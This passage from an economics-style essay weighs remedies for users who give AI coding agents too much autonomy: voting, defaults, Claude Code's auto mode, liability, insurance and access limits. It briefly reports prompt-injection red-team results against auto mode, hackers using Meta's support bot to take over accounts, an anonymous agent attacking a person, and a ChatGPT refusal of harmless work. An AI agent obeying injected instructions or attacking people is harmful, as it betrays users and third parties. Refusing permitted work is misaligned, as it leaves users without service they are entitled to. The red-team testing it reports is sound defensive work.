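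A second opinion can catch errors without any new data. Suppose the four colleagues who share a database agree that nobody may let an agent work on it unsupervised unless at least two of them think it worthwhile. If the permission is harmful (V* = −1), the chance that at least two of them favour it is 12.1%, compared with 49.9% for at least one. If the permission is good (V* = +1), the rule makes them miss it only 1.4% of the time. But this works only if the colleagues' errors are independent.

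### The principle of conformity

A team can also correct its members' errors by changing who decides. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for situations in which any one member can act for the whole group. Under it, members who want the best for the group should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They could do this through bid shading, but few people could manage the calculation. They could instead deliberate together or leave the decision to the group.

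Deliberation, which means sharing evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, takes time and may still end in disagreement. Deferring to the group doesn't require agreement. A programmer can go on believing that an agent is safe and still let others decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may act, the group is no more likely to go wrong than one person.

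People can often defer to an existing institution, such as a law or a company policy, and if there isn't one, they can create it. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to this until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for continuing. A software team could likewise keep agents off its live database until it had decided what they may do there.

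Institutions can also recreate the problem on a larger scale. If each country makes its own law about a technology that affects them all, the most optimistic country decides for all of them. The same would happen if several companies shared a system and each set its own rules for agents.

A majority vote is another option. The table compares it with the other methods for five people whose errors are independent.

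| How the five decide | Wrongly go ahead (V* = −1) | Wrongly hold back (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| One person decides for all | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Act on the average of all five estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A vote in effect follows the middle estimate, so one extreme optimist can't decide the outcome. But voting doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If all five estimates were too high by 1 on average, a vote would approve the same harmful permission half the time.

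The result also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people are unable to take an action only because they judged it a bad idea and never prepared for it. Coworkers who thought an agent too dangerous to install are in this position, and leaving them out would make a vote for permission more likely.

All of this assumes shared goals, and the principle explicitly applies to people acting "out of concern for the common good". Suppose five colleagues each run an agent on their own computer, and letting it act alone carries an expected loss of $50 a month for each of them. Four would gain $25 a month from doing so and the fifth would gain $100, so they vote four to one against it. If the fifth complies, they give up a net gain of $50 a month and nobody else is better off, because there was no error to correct.

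A vote can also fail by approving autonomy that does more harm than good. If five users each gain $50 a month after their own expected losses, while each exposes customers to an expected loss of $150, they will vote unanimously to go ahead, even if their estimates are all perfect. Giving the customers a vote would help, but only by making the users take account of other people's losses. A malicious user has no reason to respect the result.

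Conformity can suppress useful dissent even among people who share a goal. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the public might have voted differently from the insiders, and that we may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. But they accept that conformity would make things worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. A team that distrusts agents may therefore not need the conformity principle, but one whose managers are pressing everyone to use agents probably does.

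### Defaults that replace the user's judgement

Incident data and votes do little for people who never consider how much autonomy to give an agent. The default setting does affect them, because they keep whatever the product starts with.

Defaults are less effective with users who have already estimated the risk. Users A and B both saw a weighted loss of $50 against a benefit of $100, but only B had underestimated the risk. If leaving a safer default took effort worth $40 a month, both would leave it, and if it took effort worth $60, neither would. Any inconvenience great enough to stop B would therefore also stop A. A message stating the true risk, shown when they try to change the setting, could stop B without stopping A.

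Auto mode goes further than an ordinary default because it overrides some of the user's earlier decisions. Anthropic says that while auto mode is on, Claude Code sets aside allow-rules broad enough to permit almost any command, then restores them when the user leaves the mode. Anthropic also says that if a settings file in a project's folder selects bypassPermissions, the session starts in Manual mode, so one person cannot quietly loosen the checks for a whole team through such a file.

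Among the real sessions that Anthropic flagged and re-graded, serious unintended harm appeared in 2.4% of those under auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. The gap held at every severity level the company tested.

However, Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged each kind of session. If it flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often, serious harm was more common under auto mode. Users also chose their own mode at that time, so those in auto mode may have had safer tasks, or longer and riskier ones.

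Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Auto mode makes it practical to leave an agent running for hours, and the company reports that business customers who use it deliver about 25% more code changes. Still, auto mode's check blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, so it probably protects people better than their own reading of prompts.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

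Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so nearly all the protection in that test came from the models rather than from auto mode.

An automated check also has the same blind spots for everyone who uses it. If it misses a certain kind of dangerous command, it will miss it for every colleague on a shared system.

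Auto mode's check never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. But users can run the command by hand, or switch auto mode off with a keyboard shortcut unless an administrator has restricted the choice. Auto mode is therefore a good remedy for inattention but a weak one when a user is determined to go ahead. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

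### Making users pay for other people's losses

Information won't stop a user who already knows the risk and ignores other people's losses, like the one in the running example who gains $50 a month on average while other people lose $150.

Liability makes whoever causes damage pay for it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) compares the two main rules. Under strict liability, the injurer always pays. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if they took less care than the court requires. Let x be what someone spends on care, p(x) the resulting chance of an accident, and h the harm. Society does best when the total cost, x + p(x)h, is as small as possible. Someone who has to pay for all of h faces the same total, so self-interest leads them to take the right amount of care.

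Strict liability makes the informed user count the full expected loss of $200 a month, so they withdraw the permission. It can also lead users to take precautions. Suppose another user would gain $180 a month from the permission and could halve the risk with $60 worth of effort a month. Under liability, they would lose a net $20 a month without the precaution and gain $20 with it, so they would take the precaution and keep the permission.

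A negligence rule would work less well here. A user who met the standard of care, perhaps by using auto mode and keeping backups, would pay nothing for the failures that still happened, and so would have no reason to take them into account. Courts would also have to decide how much care is reasonable. They could see that a user had approved the disastrous command, but not whether that user normally read prompts carefully. Shavell describes the same difficulty in judging how attentive a driver usually is.

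Users may also argue that nobody could have foreseen what their agent did. Courts often excuse freak accidents, and Shavell gives the example of a dog that swallows nitroglycerin left at a mining site and explodes. He warns that excusing such accidents gives people less reason to learn about dangers. He adds that almost any accident looks extraordinary if someone describes it in enough detail.

### When liability isn't enough

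Liability stops informed users only if they expect to pay and can pay. The table shows how users decide when each would gain $100 a month. A failure would cost the user $5,000 and other people $15,000.

| User | Calculation | Counted loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, not liable | 1% × $5,000 | $50 | Goes ahead |
| Informed, liable | 1% × $20,000 | $200 | Stops |
| Estimates a third of the true risk, liable | 0.33% × $20,000 | $67 | Goes ahead |
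| The same user after learning the true risk | 1% × $20,000 | $200 | Stops |
| The same user, uninformed but liable for triple damages | 0.33% × $50,000 | $167 | Stops |
| Informed, but victims can trace only a quarter of failures to the user | 1% × $8,750 | $87.50 | Goes ahead |
| Informed, but can pay other people only $3,000 | 1% × $8,000 | $80 | Goes ahead |

Tripling the damages to $45,000 cancels the effect of the user's low risk estimate on external loss. But a court can't easily tell who has underestimated the risk. Under triple damages, a well-informed user would expect to lose $500 a month and would turn down a permission worth $300, although the true expected loss was only $200. It would be better to tell the mistaken user the true risk and charge everyone for the actual damage.

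Shavell supports multiplied damages for a different reason: some injurers escape liability. If victims can trace only a quarter of failures, damages of $60,000 would bring the user's expected payment back up to $150 a month. Few users could pay $60,000, though, so making up for untraced failures this way worsens the problem of users who can't pay.

Compulsory insurance deals with several of these failures. If the insurer knows that the risk is 1% a month, covering $15,000 of damage to others costs $150 a month plus the insurer's expenses. The user who could pay only $3,000 in damages must either pay the premium or give up the permission. The user who estimates a third of the true risk would count the $150 premium as well as about $17 for their own losses, and so would give up the permission without anyone having to correct their estimate.

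People who can't pay for the damage they might cause usually won't buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $10,000 who insures against $100,000 of liability spends most of the premium on covering $90,000 that they would never have had to pay.

Under compulsory insurance, a user gains nothing from being careful unless the insurer can see the precautions and charge less for them. Otherwise, Shavell notes, people may take even less care than they did before being insured. Insurers of agents could check which permission mode a user ran and whether backups existed, but users would have to share those records.

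Making the provider strictly liable would also make the price reflect the risk. Shavell shows that buyers who underestimate a product's danger buy too much of it unless its price includes the expected harm. A provider that had to cover the whole $20,000 would charge about $200 a month extra for unrestricted autonomy, and a user who would gain only $100 would decline without having to estimate the risk. However, a single price would overcharge users with good safeguards. An employer that has to pay for its employees' accidents likewise has a reason to set a strict default for all of them, and it can usually pay more than they can.

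Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling people who act for others, may not work on AI agents, which act very fast and make decisions that nobody can interpret. Holding a user, employer or provider liable avoids part of this problem, since it relies on a person or company not wanting to lose money. It still requires finding out what the agent did, and Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and establish who is liable.

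### Limits on access and the users they penalise

The alternative to charging for harm is to restrict the behaviour in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice on four considerations: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether injurers could pay, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

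Users know most about their own backups and what they gain from an agent's autonomy, which favours holding them liable for harm. Providers are likely to know more about failure rates, which favours limits on autonomy that they or a regulator could set. Liability seems adequate when an agent damages a colleague's files, since everybody knows whose agent did it and the loss may be small. The case for limits is stronger when an agent leaks thousands of customers' records, because victims may never learn where the leak started and the user probably couldn't compensate them.

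Anthropic says that Claude Code's deny rules, which forbid particular actions, apply in every mode, including the permissive bypassPermissions mode. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, can also prevent damage, but Anthropic calls it high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

A well-chosen limit can make autonomy worthwhile again. If the agent in the running example can't reach anything that belongs to other people, the $15,000 external loss disappears. The total expected loss falls from $200 to $50 a month, so a user who gains $100 can let the agent act alone.

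Less precise limits penalise people who gain a lot or have good safeguards. Suppose 100 users each gain $100 a month from unrestricted autonomy. Half of them each expose themselves and others to an expected monthly loss of $200, while the other half have isolated their agents well enough to reduce that loss to $5. A ban would prevent a net loss of $5,000 a month and sacrifice a net benefit of $4,750, so it would be barely worthwhile. If only a fifth of users were in the riskier group, a ban would prevent $2,000 of net loss and sacrifice $7,600 of net benefit.

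Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, similarly concludes that a regulator who can't tell people apart has to set a single standard of care, and that the best one suits someone who poses an average risk. In Shavell's numerical example, accidents would cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. Ideal spending on care ranges from about $69 to $92 per person, but the best uniform standard is $86.12, which is too much for the safest people and too little for the most dangerous.

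In the example, the better system depended on how far liability fell short. Liability alone did better than regulation alone when people had $70,000 and faced a 65% chance of a lawsuit after causing harm. Regulation did better when they had $60,000 and faced a 50% chance. In the first case, using both was better than using liability alone. The regulator could lower the standard to $76, which affected only people who would cause less than about $31,000 of harm, because liability led everyone else to spend more than that standard required.

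That is a good model for agents. Everyone could face a few minimum limits, such as no unsupervised deletion of shared data, while liability gave riskier users a reason to take further precautions. Limits can also vary with circumstances. Anthropic lets organisations list the code repositories, storage and web domains they trust, so that auto mode's check stops blocking routine work there. A provider could similarly exempt users who had isolated their agents, but it would need to verify the isolation, since users might exaggerate their safeguards to get the exemption.

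A large benefit to a user justifies an exemption from a ban only if it exceeds the total expected loss to everyone. If that loss is $200 a month, a user who would gain $300 has a fair complaint against the ban, but one who would gain $150 doesn't, even if they would bear only $50 of the loss themselves.

### Stopping users who want the harm

Most of these remedies are too weak for malicious users, who might learn from incident data which attacks work. Having to pay compensation deters them only if they are nearly always caught. A thief who steals $12,500 a month and has to repay it one time in ten repays only $1,250 a month on average.

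Compensation is also a poor remedy for spite. If harassing a neighbour were worth $3,000 to someone and the court valued the damage at $2,000, they could pay in full and still be $1,000 better off. Society usually wants to prohibit such an act, however much someone would pay to do it.

Criminal penalties can exceed compensation, and prison can deter people who have no money. But the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught still has to outweigh the gain. A thief who makes $12,500 a month and has a 1% monthly chance of being caught would go ahead unless the penalty felt as bad as losing $1.25 million. If the chance rose to 10%, the equivalent of $125,000 would be enough.

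Identity checks can raise that chance. If providers link each account to a real person or company, the police can trace an attack more easily, and a banned user can't simply open another account under a new name. The checks also help victims of ordinary accidents. In the running example, the user counted $87.50 and went ahead when victims could trace them only a quarter of the time. If victims could always trace the user, the user would count $200 and stop. Identity checks might also have given Scott Shambaugh someone to hold responsible, since the operator of the agent that attacked him stayed anonymous.

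The drawback is that honest people lose privacy, and some will face suspicion. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 ordinary users and ten malicious ones, a screening system that caught nine of the ten but wrongly stopped 1% of everyone else would stop 100 honest users, so about 92% of the people it stopped would be honest. Providers could reduce the problem by screening only people who ask for the widest access, since malicious users may be common in that small group. But some attackers would then ask for less access.

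Providers can also refuse to help, by training models to decline harmful tasks or by blocking actions and closing accounts. Refusals don't depend on catching anyone afterwards, but they sometimes stop legitimate work. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send a harmless email that imitated a common attack, it refused, citing OpenAI's safety checks.

Designers of permission systems have also given little attention to malicious users. Only one of the 21 proposals reviewed by Michael and Roesner considered them. Michael and Roesner note that a customer service agent must serve many people without letting any of them use it against the others, and cite a report that hackers used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts. In a case like that, the agent's access matters more than its willingness to obey, because a thief can't persuade the agent to reset a password if the system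 requires proof of ownership.

Identity checks and refusals by a provider do not affect attackers who run open models on their own machines. The remaining defenses against them are the security of the systems they target and ordinary law enforcement.

### When only the user can lose

A large appetite for risk may need no remedy if the user understands the risk and bears all of it. Forbidding the permission would cost user A a net $50 a month and help nobody.

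A 1977 article in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends this freedom by arguing that people knowingly accept danger for the benefits that come with it. They would be safer in a house without stairs, or if they paid someone else to clear their snow, but many prefer to have stairs and shovel the snow themselves. The user of an agent also knows best how much an uninterrupted afternoon is worth to them.

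But the article assumes that people judge the dangers accurately, which the evidence on permission prompts makes doubtful for agents. Users like B, who would lose $50 a month by their own standards, may be as common as users like A. In that case a ban gains nothing overall, because it takes from A what it saves for B. A ban would be justified only if users like B were the majority and nobody could inform them more cheaply.

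Another argument for paternalism is that few losses fall entirely on the user. An inbox contains other people's messages, and someone who loses their savings may have children to support. This is a good reason to count losses to other people accurately, but it doesn't justify restricting an agent that can damage only its user's music collection.

A user who enjoys the gamble is a harder case. Suppose someone with a weight of 0.4 would gain only $30 a month from granting the permission. They know the expected loss is $50 but count it as $20, so they go ahead, for an average net loss of $20 a month. They understand both the odds and the stakes, and people buy lottery tickets on similar terms, though a paternalist could still say they need protecting from themselves. A reminder of the true cost seems reasonable here, but a prohibition would need some further reason, such as a possible loss from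 which the user could never recover.

Automatic backups and safer defaults mostly avoid the conflict between protecting users and respecting their choices, because users can still grant an agent broad autonomy. Backups let people who knowingly take risks recover when something goes wrong, and safer defaults protect people who never meant to take those risks. Constant prompts are harder to defend because they interrupt everyone every day, and tired users may switch off all protection to escape them.

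### Choosing a remedy when the cause is unknown

| Remedy | User misjudges the risk | User ignores others' losses | User wants the harm | User understands and bears the whole risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete incident data | Works | No effect | May help the attacker | No effect |
| Second opinions or a majority vote | Work if errors are independent | Work only if the people at risk take part | No effect | May block a good choice |
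| Auto mode as the default | Works unless switched off | Prevents some harm unless switched off | Easy to avoid | Small cost, and the user can opt out |
| Liability | Fails if the estimate is too low | Works if victims can trace the user and the user can pay | Too weak alone | No effect |
| Compulsory insurance | Corrects for losses to others | Works | Too weak alone | No effect |
| Limits on access | Work | Work | Work if the user can't lift them | May cost the user a real benefit |
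| Identity checks and criminal penalties | Little effect | Help victims trace the user | Work on users whom the authorities can trace and reach | Cost some privacy |

A company or provider can usually see that a user chose a permissive setting but not why, so it should start with measures that work against most causes, beginning with limits on access to other people's data and money. These limits prevent the worst losses to others whether the user is careless, selfish or malicious, and a user who was risking only their own files loses nothing.

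An automated check is the next remedy to try. If it halved the remaining risk in the running example, it would save even a bold, well-informed user $25 a month, so they should accept it unless its interruptions cost them more. Anyone who still wants to switch it off should see the true risk first. Those who then switch it off are more likely to have accepted the risk or to be ignoring other people's losses. If other people could still lose, compulsory insurance would make the user count that loss, whether they had accepted the risk or were ignoring others' losses.

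Refusal makes sense when a single failure could do more damage to others than the user or an insurer could pay for. An employer that can't tell why someone wants unrestricted access to its customer database should refuse, but it can let that person's agent work freely on an isolated copy filled with made-up customer records.
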